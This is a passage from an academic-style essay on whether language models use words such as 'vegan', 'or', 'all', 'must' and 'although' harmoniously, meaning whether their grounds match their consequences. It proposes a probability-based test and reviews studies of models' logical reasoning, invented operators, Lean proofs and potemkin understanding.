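"Contains no butter" is a harmonious consequence of calling the cake vegan, because the ground already supports it and the word "vegan" adds almost nothing. The word does add "low in calories", which the ground does not support. The model accepted "vegan" on a ground that does not mention calories, then used the word to reach a conclusion it had rated unlikely on the same ground.

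The previous section gives a limit for the label effect. If the model gives C a probability of 0.97 after G, coherent probabilities allow a label effect of at most 0.03 in either direction. We can check this for calories with the law of total probability. Let x be the probability that a cake is low in calories if it has no animal ingredients and yet is not vegan:

P(low in calories | G) = 0.97 × 0.35 + 0.03 × x

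Even if x is 0, the right-hand side is about 0.34. The model's answer was 0.15, so no value of x makes its figures consistent. For butter, the label effect of 0.01 is within the limit.

The label effect would also be zero if the word never affected the model's predictions. To rule this out, we remove the ground and give the model only "the cake is vegan". If the probability of "contains no butter" rises from 0.20 for an unspecified cake to 0.97, the model does draw consequences from the word, and its small label effect means that the ground and the word support the same conclusion.

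### Getting the word back and replacing it

The label effect shows whether a word's consequences go beyond its grounds. The consequences could also fall short of the grounds, as they do for quantum "or". We test for this with the counterpart of local expansion, starting from the listed consequences and seeing whether the model re-derives the concept. In a new conversation, where the model can't look back at the word, we state that the cake contains no butter, milk, eggs, honey or gelatine, and ask whether it is vegan.

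If the answer is "vegan" with a probability of 0.94, the consequences recover nearly all the content of the ground. If the probability is only 0.40, we should first check whether the list left out an ingredient such as lard. If a fuller list doesn't help, the model requires more for applying the word than it infers from the word.

We can also use this step to find out how the model connects "vegan" with low calories, by adding to the listed consequences that the cake is high in calories. If the probability of "vegan" hardly changes, the model has merely associated the word with low calories, just as Sander thinks some words lead hearers to a stereotype without encoding it. If the probability falls sharply, the model treats low calories as close to a requirement for being vegan.

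The last part of the test adapts Belnap's uniqueness condition. We invent two words, "dorvan" and "plimmish", and give the model the same grounds and consequences for both, taken from our list for "vegan". The model should infer that whatever is dorvan is plimmish, and the reverse, and it should give every conclusion the same probability whichever word we use. If it doesn't, something other than the stated rules is affecting its answers, perhaps the sound of the words.

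If the invented words are interchangeable, we can compare them with the real word. Suppose the probability of "low in calories" is 0.18 after "so the cake is dorvan" and 0.35 after "so the cake is vegan". The two words have the same listed rules, so the gap comes from something the model learned about "vegan" in training that our list leaves out.

### Who supplies the word

A shopper who reads "vegan" on a cake box learns what is in the cake and also that someone chose to advertise it as vegan. Cakes advertised this way may well be lower in calories than others. So if a user tells the model that the cake is vegan, a higher probability for "low in calories" may be reasonable. The word adds evidence unless the model infers it from the ground.

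More generally, someone who has received no new evidence should not be able to predict which way their own probabilities will move. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models' reasoning follows this principle. Models reasoned about forecasting questions, contested opinions and papers submitted to a conference, and another model scored how confident each answer was at the start and at the end. The initial score predicted the change across models, subjects and prompts, which it would not do if the reasoning were unbiased. The models tended to move further towards the view they started with. The scores measure the confidence expressed in the text, which may not match the models' own probabilities.

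The principle implies that if the model itself chooses between "vegan" and "not vegan", the changes in its probability for a conclusion should average to zero, weighted by how often it chooses each. The results of He and colleagues suggest that models may not meet this standard exactly even for words with nothing wrong with them, so it is safer to compare a word's label effect with that of other words than with zero.

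The researcher can type "so the cake is vegan" into the model's turn. A model without hidden reasoning calculates its probabilities from the text so far, so they are the same whether it wrote that sentence or the researcher did. The sentence still has to be one the model would very probably have written, which is another reason to measure the probability of "vegan" first.

A model's response to a statement can depend heavily on whose turn it appears in. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then passed on advice from a fictitious second model, with a stated accuracy, and asked for a final choice. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice, and 32.5% of the time when "xx" replaced that choice.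 It also gave contrary advice more weight than a Bayesian calculation would justify. Because models can hold on to their own statements and overreact to others', a study that mixed the two would not measure the effect of the word "vegan".

### Extra text, answer bias and noise

Any additional text may change a model's probabilities a little. Kim and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, although it had received no new information. We therefore need a condition in which a neutral sentence, such as "so that is what the cake is like", replaces the label. Kumaran and colleagues used a similar baseline, in which "xx" replaced both the model's first answer and the advice. Any change in the model's answer in that baseline had to come from random sampling or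 small differences in the prompt.

With these controls, the invented results for "low in calories" might look like this:

| Text between the ground and the question | Probability |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.15 |
| a neutral sentence, in the model's turn | 0.16 |
| "so the cake is dorvan", in the model's turn | 0.18 |
| "so the cake is vegan", in the model's turn | 0.35 |
| "the cake is vegan", from the user | 0.42 |

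About 0.03 of the label effect of 0.20 would occur with any label, so about 0.17 is specific to "vegan". The additional 0.07 when the user supplies the word may be a reasonable response to being told something.

The form of the question can also affect the answer. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models legal texts and asked, for example, whether a sentence was a definition. Some questions offered two neutral options and others asked for "yes" or "no". People tend to agree with what a survey suggests, but in English these models leaned towards "no". Answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31% to 203% when a yes/no question replaced the neutral one. Four of the five models also leaned towards "no" when asked whether they disagreed, where "no" means agreement. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

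These are older models, and the bias can also be toward "yes". The very small model in the tests by Hasan and colleagues answered "yes" to nearly everything. A test can correct for bias in either direction by offering two full answers, "low in calories" and "not low in calories", in both orders, and by also asking the reversed question.

The label effect is a difference between two probabilities, so a constant bias would partly cancel out. But the bias could still hide an effect by pushing both probabilities close to 0 or 1. A probability of 0.96 for "contains no butter" has little room to rise, so the test should also include listed consequences that start lower.

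Models can judge even a notion as simple as "complementary" inconsistently, so the test should state the ground in several ways ("made entirely from plants", "contains nothing from animals") and cover soups and biscuits as well as cakes. If the label effect for calories appears with only one phrasing, it is evidence about that phrasing rather than about "vegan".

When we can't see a model's probabilities, we have to sample answers and count them. With 100 answers in each condition, the standard error of the difference between 0.15 and 0.35 is about 0.06, and with 1,000 it is about 0.02. We could detect an effect of 0.20 with either sample size, but for an effect of 0.05, just over the limit of 0.03, we would need several thousand answers.

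### What a pass or a failure would show

A model passes if the word adds no more to its grounds than the limit and the baselines allow, if the listed consequences lead back to the word, and if two words with the same rules are interchangeable. Passing would show that the model's inferences to and from the word match for the conclusions we tested. It would not show that the concept is good, since a model that already gave a high probability to Germans being cruel would pass with "Boche", as the committed xenophobe would.

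A failure means the model's probabilities for the ground, the word and the conclusion don't fit together. In the case of calories, the fault is in what the model infers from "vegan", because the ground doesn't support the conclusion. But a label effect can also be a sign that a word is useful. Suppose the ground is a list of thirty ingredients, and the model's probability for "contains no milk" is 0.75 after the list but 0.97 once it has written "so the cake is vegan". The conclusion follows from the list, and writing the word helped the model reach it. The concept of temperature, Brandom's example, is useful in the same way.

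We can't distinguish these cases by the size of the label effect. We have to ask Brandom's question, whether the ground supports the conclusion, and answer it from outside the model. The test is therefore best understood as a way to find inferences that need this kind of justification.

The test so far measures inference in the probability sense. Researchers could repeat it with stated judgements by asking whether each conclusion follows, or with use, by having the model choose a dessert for someone who is counting calories. The results might differ. (A later section compares models' definitions of ordinary words with how they apply them.)

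### Elenchus

Two existing systems extract or use a model's material inferences, though neither tests for harmony. *Elenchus* (Allen, March 2026) presents a program of the same name for turning an expert's knowledge into a set of implications of the kind that Hlobil and Brandom's theory starts from.

The expert states what they accept and what they deny. A language model plays the sceptic and looks for tensions, which are claims that the expert can't coherently accept certain sentences while denying certain others. If the expert contests a tension, it is dropped. If they instead withdraw or refine a statement, the program records the corresponding implication as good. The recorded implications, together with those that containment requires, form a base to which Hlobil and Brandom's logical words can be added.

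Allen tried the program on a 350-word passage from PROV-O, a web standard for recording where data came from, with a co-editor of the standard's specifications as the expert. The model extracted ten initial commitments and raised seven challenges, and the dialogue ended with 19 commitments and nine implications. Six of the seven challenges matched design problems that a retrospective study had reconstructed from 8,820 emails and other records. Allen describes the case as illustrative. The expert already knew about these problems, so the match shows that the dialogue can organise existing knowledge but does not show that it can discover new knowledge.

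The implications in the finished base do not always chain together. The base contains an implication from "an entity is a thing with fixed aspects" to the claim that what counts as one entity depends on context, and another from that claim to one about the standard's optional terms, but none from the first sentence to the last. Allen connects this with the designers' wish to keep a small core separate from its extensions. But apart from the implications that containment supplies, the base counts an implication as good only if the expert accepted it in the dialogue. An implication may therefore be missing because nobody raised it, rather than because the expert rejected it.

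Elenchus could help with the first part of a harmony test, since an expert has approved its list of implications. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes the same division of labour in general terms, with models generating possible moves in a conversation and people determining their standing. However, the expert only considers tensions that the model proposes, so, as Allen acknowledges, the list may have systematic gaps where the model misses something. If the same model then took the test, the list would be least reliable in the areas where the model is weakest.

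### Logics that use a model's judgements

In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a reasoning program that drew its facts from a language model would become useless as soon as the model contradicted itself. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement.

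Allen and colleagues' program asks a model whether it can verify each simple statement and, separately, whether it can refute it. This follows the bilateralist idea that assertion and denial each have their own conditions. The model may verify the statement, refute it, do both or do neither, and the program stores the result so that it stays fixed during a proof. They prove that the logic remains sound and complete when its simple statements get their values this way. This guarantee applies to the reasoning from the model's judgements, which may themselves be inaccurate.

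They tested the method on questions from two factual benchmarks with six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking the two questions, rather than just asking whether an answer was true, raised the score on a standard measure of accuracy by about 0.06. But the score counted only the cases with a definite verdict, which were slightly over half. In about 30% of cases, the models both verified and refuted the same answer.

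The program's best demonstration has the same form as the argument about Lessing. Allen and colleagues wrote a small set of medical rules and facts, some of them deliberately wrong:

1. Valium is a benzodiazepine. (fact)
2. Valium is not addictive. (from 1, by the false rule that benzodiazepines are not addictive)

The program drew 712 conclusions like line 2 and asked GPT-4o about each one directly. It found 92 contradictions, including one for each of 25 opioids that the rules implied were not addictive. It could still reason about everything else.

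This procedure detects a class word that leads from a good ground to a bad consequence. However, the false rule came from people, so the program found a conflict between their rules and the model's judgement. To test the model's own concept of a benzodiazepine, we would need to take the rule from the model's own inferences with the word. We would also need a baseline, because a model that both verifies and refutes 30% of single statements will produce many contradictions that are unrelated to the concept being tested.

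## Do models use logical words by matching rules?

The usual rules for introducing "and", "or" and "if" are in harmony with the rules for inferring from them, so a model that followed both would use these words harmoniously. If it introduced a word correctly but inferred too much or too little from it, its use of that word would be out of harmony. Harmony is easier to test for logical words than for "vegan", because a program can check whether a step is valid without anyone first listing the word's grounds and consequences.

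### Checking proofs one step at a time

Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, tested five models on 817 logic problems from four existing benchmarks. Each problem gives some premises and a hypothesis. The model has to say whether the premises prove the hypothesis, disprove it or, in three of the benchmarks, leave it uncertain. Most of the models were small or fast versions, such as GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The method has three stages:

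1. The model writes a proof as a list of steps. For each step it gives the claim, the premises or earlier steps that support it, and the name of the rule.
2. The same model translates each step separately into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some". A theorem prover called Prover9 tries to derive the claim from its stated support. If Prover9 fails, the program discards the step.
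3. If the model's own answer was "uncertain", Prover9 tries to prove or disprove the hypothesis from the premises and the remaining steps.

Later steps rely on earlier ones, so the first two stages measure inference in the use sense. In the three benchmarks that allow "uncertain", Prover9 accepted 93% of the steps. The share it rejected depended heavily on the rule:

| Rule named by the model | Example | Rejected |
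|---|---|---|
| "and" introduction | Bob is cold. Bob is red. So Bob is cold and red. | 1.9% |
| "and" elimination | Bob is cold and red. So Bob is cold. | 2.5% |
| modus ponens ("if" elimination) | If Bob is cold, he is smart. Bob is cold. So Bob is smart. | 2.8% |
| disjunctive syllogism | Forest is stealthy or camouflaged. Forest is not camouflaged. So Forest is stealthy. | 4.0% |
| universal instantiation | All smart people are furry. So if Bob is smart, he is furry. | 11.5% |
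| compound step | several inferences at once | 21.5% |
| semantic equivalence | Beijing is in northern China. So Beijing is not in southern China. | 28.7% |

We can compare the two rules for "and" directly, and the models rarely went wrong with either. The small difference in error rates gives no reason to think that the models infer more from a statement with "and" than they require to assert it. If the same rates held for detours, at most 4.4% of detours through "and" would contain a rejected step.

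We can't make this comparison for "if" or "or", because the list of rules the models could choose from didn't include introducing "if" by assuming A and deriving B, or proof by cases. Disjunctive syllogism draws a consequence from "or", but it also needs "not".

### Why the prover rejects good inferences

A step can fail because it relies on something missing from the premises, so the high rates at the bottom of the table don't mean that models misunderstand "all". One problem had the premise that all restaurants with a rating above 9 are in Yelp's recommendations. DeepSeek V4 Flash inferred that if Subway has a rating above 9, it is in Yelp's recommendations. Prover9 rejected the step because the premises didn't include the fact that Subway is a restaurant. Similarly, the step about Beijing failed because the premises didn't rule out a city being in both northern and southern China.

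Both steps are good material inferences, the kind Sellars expected competent speakers to make. The prover has no facts about restaurants or compass directions, so some of its rejections reflect ordinary knowledge that the model added to the premises. The overall rate was 15.0% on FOLIO, a benchmark that experts wrote in fairly natural English, and about 5% on the other two benchmarks, which are more artificial.

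Compound steps often failed because the model did not list everything they relied on. Its explanation used an unlisted premise or earlier step in a quarter of the rejected compound steps, but in only 4.2% of the accepted ones. Other rejected "steps" were remarks rather than inferences, such as "No information about whether the lion likes the dog is present".

A bad translation can also make the prover reject a good step or accept a bad one. In one problem, a premise was that everyone who either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults can express themselves. The intended meaning was "one or the other but not both", but GPT-5 Nano translated it as an ordinary "or". This made the premises contradict each other, so Prover9 could prove anything, and it "proved" a hypothesis that the original premises disprove. Contradictory translations caused 41 of the 52 cases in which Prover9 changed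 an answer to a wrong one. The rejection rates could therefore be higher or lower than the rate at which the models misapplied a rule, and Canoğlu and Qara say they do not treat a rejected step as invalid.

### What the filter does for accuracy

Canoğlu and Qara also varied what Prover9 could use when it took over after an "uncertain" answer. The figures are averages over the five models and four benchmarks.

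| What Prover9 could use | Accuracy of final answers |
|---|---|
| nothing (the model's answer stands) | 83.6% |
| the premises only | 90.3% |
| the premises and all the model's steps | 88.8% |
| the premises and the accepted steps | 91.0% |

Most of the improvement came from running the prover on the original problem. Adding every step the model had written made the results worse than adding none. Prover9 then turned 89 correct "uncertain" answers into wrong ones, compared with 19 when it used only the accepted steps. In 72 of the 89 cases, its premises included at least one rejected step. Many rejected steps were sensible, but enough were harmful to make the filter worthwhile. Most of the harm came from one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

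The models' main weakness was that they stopped too early. On ProverQA, the hardest benchmark, they answered "uncertain" to 47.4% of the problems that the premises do settle, but gave the opposite of the right answer to only 1.4%. One easier problem said that Bob is cold and red, and asked whether he is green. The proof that he isn't takes five steps:

1. Bob is smart. (cold people are smart)
2. Bob is furry. (smart people are furry)
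3. Bob is big. (furry, red people are big)
4. Bob is kind. (big people are kind)
5. Bob is not green. (kind, big people are not green)

Grok 4.3 wrote the first step, then concluded that nothing connected Bob with being green. It had applied the rule correctly but did not find the next one. The rules for a logical word specify which steps are allowed, but not which of those steps is useful.

### "Or" and proof by cases

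An earlier study, *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (Hsiao and Dutta, 2025), covers both rules for "or", but with much weaker models. It tested 23 open models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, on 100 problems for each of six rules. The problems used invented words, and the prompts included worked examples. A program compared each model's written proof with the correct one, so this study also measures use.

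Every model scored above 95% on the simpler rules, including both rules for "and" and the introduction rule for "or". Proof by cases was far harder. One version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, never succeeded, and a model with 1.1 billion parameters scored 53%. A model that can put "A or B" into a proof but can't reason from it by cases resembles someone using quantum "or", whose elimination rule is too weak.

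However, the imbalance may come mostly from the need for temporary assumptions rather than from "or". Proof by cases requires the model to make an assumption, follow it to a conclusion, drop it and repeat this with another. The models did no better on proof by contradiction, which also needs a temporary assumption. The largest GPT-2 scored 0%, and a slightly larger model from another developer scored 22%. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare proofs of the same length that differ only in which rule for "or" they use.

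Hsiao and Dutta suggest that proof by cases becomes possible at about 1.1 billion parameters. Their own results count against this, since a model with only 270 million scored 41%. Further training on correct proofs raised that model to 66%, but reduced a closely related one from 30% to 4%. Training therefore seems to matter more than size. (A later section describes what researchers have found inside models that carry out deductions.)

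### "All", "some" and "no"

Syllogisms test the words "all", "some" and "no". "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion but is invalid, because the premises would still be true if roses were trees. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, asked 14 models whether the conclusions of 160 syllogisms follow. They wrote 40 by hand and made three variants of each: one with the premises swapped, one with invented nouns such as "blargs", and one with both changes. The models answered "correct" or "incorrect", so the test measures their stated judgements.

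The average accuracy was 81.7%, but six models scored above 95%, led by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 99.6%, while five scored below 70%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave the same answer to all four versions of a syllogism 99% of the time, so its judgements about "all" and "some" hardly depended on which nouns the syllogism used.

The weaker models made different kinds of mistakes. Qwen3-Next Thinking was almost always right when it called a syllogism valid, but it recognised only 42.8% of the valid ones. Gemma 3 27B recognised 93.1% of them, but 39% of the syllogisms it called valid were invalid. Qwen may have inferred too little from the premises and Gemma too much, but the same pattern would appear if Qwen generally favoured the answer "invalid" and Gemma the answer "valid".

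The same preference distorts another of the study's results. Poddar and colleagues report that 12 of the 14 models did better when logic agreed with belief than when the two conflicted. The average gap across all 14 was about 11 percentage points. But they counted conclusions about "blargs" as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 problems in which logic and belief agree are invalid, and that 58 of the 78 in which they conflict are valid. A model that ignored the content and always answered "incorrect" would score 78% on the first set and 26% on the second, which would look like a strong belief bias. Llama 3.2 3B, which had the largest gap, recognised only 16.2% of the valid syllogisms and scored 82% and 35% on the two sets. For the four best models the gap was under 2 points.

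### "Must" and "might"

With "must" and "might", the models of 2024 contradicted themselves. Consider this argument:

1. If Fido is not inside, he must be outside.
2. It is not the case that Fido must be outside.
3. So Fido is inside.

If we have no idea where Fido is, lines 1 and 2 both seem true, but we can't conclude line 3. We could replace line 2 with "Fido might not be outside", which means the same thing. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 29 models on arguments of both kinds. Some models accepted the version with "not must" and rejected the version with "might not", although they also accepted that the two phrases imply each other.

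Holliday and colleagues suggest that these models were following the shape of the sentences. The version with "not must" looks like modus tollens, the valid pattern "if A, then B; not B; so not A". The version with "might not" doesn't, so on this account the models judged whether its conclusion followed. The models had a similar problem with arguments that use "or" in place of "if". Even versions of GPT-4 were inconsistent on these, including when they reasoned in writing first. When the researchers asked the relevant questions in a single conversation, leading models still often contradicted themselves, and how often depended on the order of the questions.

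This failure resembles a failure of Belnap's uniqueness condition. If two expressions imply each other, swapping them should not change what follows. Testing only whether a model accepts the rules for "must" would have missed the problem, because the models accepted the rule that links the two expressions but didn't apply it when judging a longer argument.

Almost all the models also accepted the inference from "the keys might be upstairs and they might be downstairs" to "the keys might be both upstairs and downstairs". The models in Hasan and colleagues' study, described earlier, often made the same mistake with "probably".

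Logicians study several systems of rules for "must". In the standard account, "must A" is true if A holds in every possible situation that counts as accessible from this one. If every situation is accessible from itself, "must A" implies A. That implication fails when "must" expresses a duty, since people don't always do what they must. Andrieu and Sileo (2026), in *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, used this difference to test whether models follow the rules they are given. They paired problems that had identical formulas but different stated conditions, so that the correct answers were opposite. When answering directly, four of five recent models did worse than a baseline that used only the condition. DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the five, scored 4.4% when it answered directly and 88.1% on the same prompts when it reasoned first. When no conditions were stated, the models often agreed with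 each other, but the familiar logic that fitted best varied between models.

### Invented operators

A model cannot rely on familiar logic to interpret a word it has never seen. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, invented names for five logical operators and defined each with a truth table. For example, "A BLIF B" is true only if A is true and B is false, and "A TARN B" is true only if both are false. The models then worked out the value of expressions such as "(A BLIF B) BLIF C".

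We can read rules for BLIF off its table. From "A" and "not B" we may infer "A BLIF B", and from "A BLIF B" we may infer both "A" and "not B", so the rules are in harmony. But the models were given the table, not the rules, so the experiment tests whether they can apply a stated meaning. That is only part of what an inferentialist would want to know.

With one operator, four of the five models scored 100% and the fifth scored at least 96%. With two, GPT-4o's accuracy on TARN fell to 36%, worse than guessing, though it still scored 96% on BLIF. Its accuracy also fell to 62% on ordinary "if", so the new words were not the cause. GPT-4o answered most of these questions in a few words. With three operators, it began to write out its reasoning, and its accuracy on TARN rose to 98%. In a separate trial with two operators, asking it to show its work raised its accuracy on TARN from 33% to 100%.

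For Llama 3.1 70B, the unfamiliar operators were harder in themselves. With eight operators to work out, it scored 94.5% on familiar ones and 66.5% on the four new ones. It scored 96% on ZENT, which means "A or B but not both", so strange meanings gave it more trouble than strange names. Familiar words also interfered with new ones. Claude Sonnet 4 made 14 mistakes with two uses of DREM, which is true if both sides have the same value, and each time it gave the answer that "and" would have given.

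Claude Sonnet 4 made the strangest errors, on expressions with seven operators. In 31 cases every written step was correct and the last one gave "true", but the model then answered "false". Eight of these cases involved ordinary "if". When Rao and colleagues showed Claude its own reasoning in a new conversation and asked what value the last step had reached, it answered correctly all 31 times. The problem almost disappeared with eight operators, and in a related test it disappeared completely when the prompt told the model to look up each step in the table.

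GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2024 and 2025, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, was nearly perfect throughout. The errors still matter for testing harmony, because a model can score perfectly on its steps and get the answer wrong. A researcher who measures the grounds by checking steps therefore has to measure the consequences by checking steps too.

### Old words with new definitions

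It is harder to give an old word a new meaning. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, wrote 30 short prompts about logic and circuits, some of which redefine a standard symbol. In the algebra of circuits, AB normally means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". One prompt said that AB now means A + B, and asked for a simpler form of AB + A′B. With the new definition the expression is always true:

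1. AB + A′B (given)
2. (A + B) + (A′ + B) (by the new definition)
3. Always true (since either A or A′ holds)

ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both answered "B", which is correct only with the usual meaning. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the new definition here. But when another prompt said that a NAND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, which is how an AND gate works, Claude rejected that definition and used the standard one.

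On the seven redefinition prompts, two of the models made one mistake each (86%) and the other made two (71%). Thota and colleagues describe these as the hardest prompts for all three models, but in their figures two of the models did equally badly on another type, and ChatGPT did slightly worse on one. It is also debatable whether Claude made a mistake about NAND, since a reader could reasonably take the prompt's definition for an error. The study is too small to show how often models ignore definitions, but it shows that recent ones sometimes do. This is a good reason to use invented words such as "dorvan" in a test of harmony, because a model may go on using the old rules for a real word after we have stated new ones.

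### "Because" and "although"

The experiments with BLIF supplied a new logical word and kept everything else familiar. Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025), in *WUGNECTIVES*, did the reverse, and used ordinary connecting words with invented nouns. Suppose someone says one of these sentences:

- Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes.
- Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes.

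In both cases we can infer that wugs are leafy vegetables. The researchers asked 17 open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, 8,880 questions of this kind about 41 connectives. For most models, they measured stated judgement by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after the question.

Most models did somewhat better than chance with "because" and similar words. A model with extra training in reasoning did best, scoring more than 75% on words that give a cause and 82% on phrases such as "for example". All 17 models, including the reasoning model, were at chance with "although", "even though" and other words used to concede a point. Larger models did no better overall, and more common words were no easier.

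Earlier research had found that language models are generally good at predicting which connective fits between two familiar statements. This task tests the grounds for "although", because the model uses world knowledge to choose the word. Brubaker and colleagues tested the consequences, by checking what models could infer about the world from the word. If both results hold for the same models, those models can choose "although" where it fits but can't infer anything new from it. This is the clearest sign of a mismatch in these experiments, although different researchers tested the two halves on different models.

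"Although" might be especially hard for models because, like "but" in "She is poor but honest", it adds a contrast without changing whether the sentence is true. A model could treat "although" as "and" and rarely write anything false. But the inference about wugs depends entirely on the contrast, because we can infer nothing about wugs from "I hate leafy vegetables and I prefer wugs to daxes". When the researchers used real nouns, so that the models had already learned the answer, performance improved for all types of connective, but least for those like "although". People also take longer to process such words, so the difficulty isn't unique to models.

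### How Lean generates elimination rules

In a proof assistant, a model has no choice but to follow the rules. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its core program checks every step. To define a connective in Lean, we list its constructors, which are its introduction rules. The definition of "or" has two:

```
inductive Or (a b : Prop) : Prop
  | inl (h : a) : Or a b
  | inr (h : b) : Or a b
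```

The second line turns a proof of a, called h, into a proof of "a or b", and the third line does the same for b. Lean automatically generates the elimination rule, called the recursor, with a case for each constructor. To prove C from "a or b", we have to prove C from a and prove C from b. This is the same rule we would derive using general-elimination harmony. Lean also treats a constructor followed immediately by the recursor as equal to the matching case, so the local reduction for "or" is part of the language.

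The method also applies to concepts other than connectives. The natural numbers have two constructors, zero and "the number after n". The recursor that Lean generates for them is mathematical induction. To prove that every number has a property, we prove that zero has it and that, if n has it, so does the number after n.

If we define tonk by its introduction rule alone, Lean generates the same harmless elimination rule as Read's procedure. We could still declare Prior's rule as an axiom, but it would appear whenever someone asked Lean to list the axioms that a proof depends on. Lean rejects the definition of the paradoxical sentence R, whose introduction rule is "from 'not R', infer R". This is because "not R" means "if R, then a contradiction", and a constructor may not use the thing it defines as the condition of an "if". This restriction on introduction rules prevents the inconsistency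 that Read was willing to accept.

Some of Lean's logic doesn't come from constructors. "If" is built into the language, and the classical step from "not not A" to A rests on axioms, chiefly a version of the axiom of choice. Most mathematicians who use Lean accept these axioms. Lean therefore needs axioms for the same part of classical logic that Dummett and Prawitz could not derive from harmonious rules.

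### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, according to their notice *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

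Every step of such a proof obeys the rules, however long the proof is. For a very long proof, this would be almost impossible without a checker. Even if a model had a 99.9999% chance of getting each line right, and errors were independent, its chance of writing 17 million correct lines in a row would be about 4 in 100 million. With a checker, the model can try again after a mistake, so the finished proof doesn't show how many steps Claude got wrong along the way, which is what Canoğlu and Qara measured.

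The proof does give evidence about choosing steps. Lean can reject an invalid step, but it can't identify which of the many permitted steps will lead to a proof. Grok 4.3 failed with Bob at this kind of choice. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Working in Lean also removes most of the translation problem, because the steps are already in a formal language. People only have to check that the theorem and its definitions match what mathematicians mean by them.

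The harmony in the proof comes from Lean, which would have rejected any attempt to infer more from "or" than its constructors allow. Claude may therefore still use "or" differently in English. The attempts that Lean rejected would be better evidence, and a researcher could sort them by rule. If a model often tried to infer more from a word than its constructors allow, but seldom introduced the word wrongly, its own use of the word would be out of harmony even though every proof it finished was correct.

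## Do models apply ordinary concepts as they define them?

No program like Lean can check how a model uses "haiku" or "vegetarian", so researchers check whether the model's answers about a concept agree with each other. Most of this work compares the model's definition of a concept with how the model applies it. If a model states that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables but accepts a poem with a nine-syllable middle line as a haiku, it is not applying the word on the grounds it gave.

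### Keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, began by explaining why exams work for people. An exam can test a concept with only a tiny fraction of the possible questions because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will reveal the mistake.

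The paper makes this precise. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that gives 1 to every string it counts as a valid use of the concept and 0 to every other string. One interpretation, f*, is correct. Let H be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that:

if f is in H, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must therefore understand the whole concept. A language model might not, because its interpretation may lie outside H. If a model answers every question in S correctly but its interpretation f differs from the correct one, f*, it has potemkin understanding, and each x it gets wrong is a potemkin. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

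In the paper's main example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

By this definition, whether a model's failure is a potemkin depends partly on how people perform. If many people could define a concept but not use it, the definition would not be a keystone, and a model with the same trouble would be failing in the same way as those people.

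### What the failure rates measure

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, such as the haiku, nine came from game theory, and eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. A correct definition served as the keystone. The models then had to use each concept in three ways:

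- Classifying: say whether an example is an instance of the concept.
- Generating: write an instance that meets extra conditions, such as being about friendship and including the word "gravity".
- Editing: change or complete an example so that it becomes an instance, or stops being one.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For those they defined correctly, the reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

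Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classifying because guessing would give the wrong answer half the time, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance. The figure of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified about 27% of the examples. Doubling is a reasonable way to show how close a score is to chance, but it makes classifying look harder than generating, although the models made fewer mistakes at it. The other two figures are ordinary error rates. GPT-4o's 0.38 for generating, for instance, means that it failed in 12 of 32 attempts.

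The items themselves are a more serious problem. The table gives undoubled error rates for each domain, averaged over the seven models.

| Domain | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

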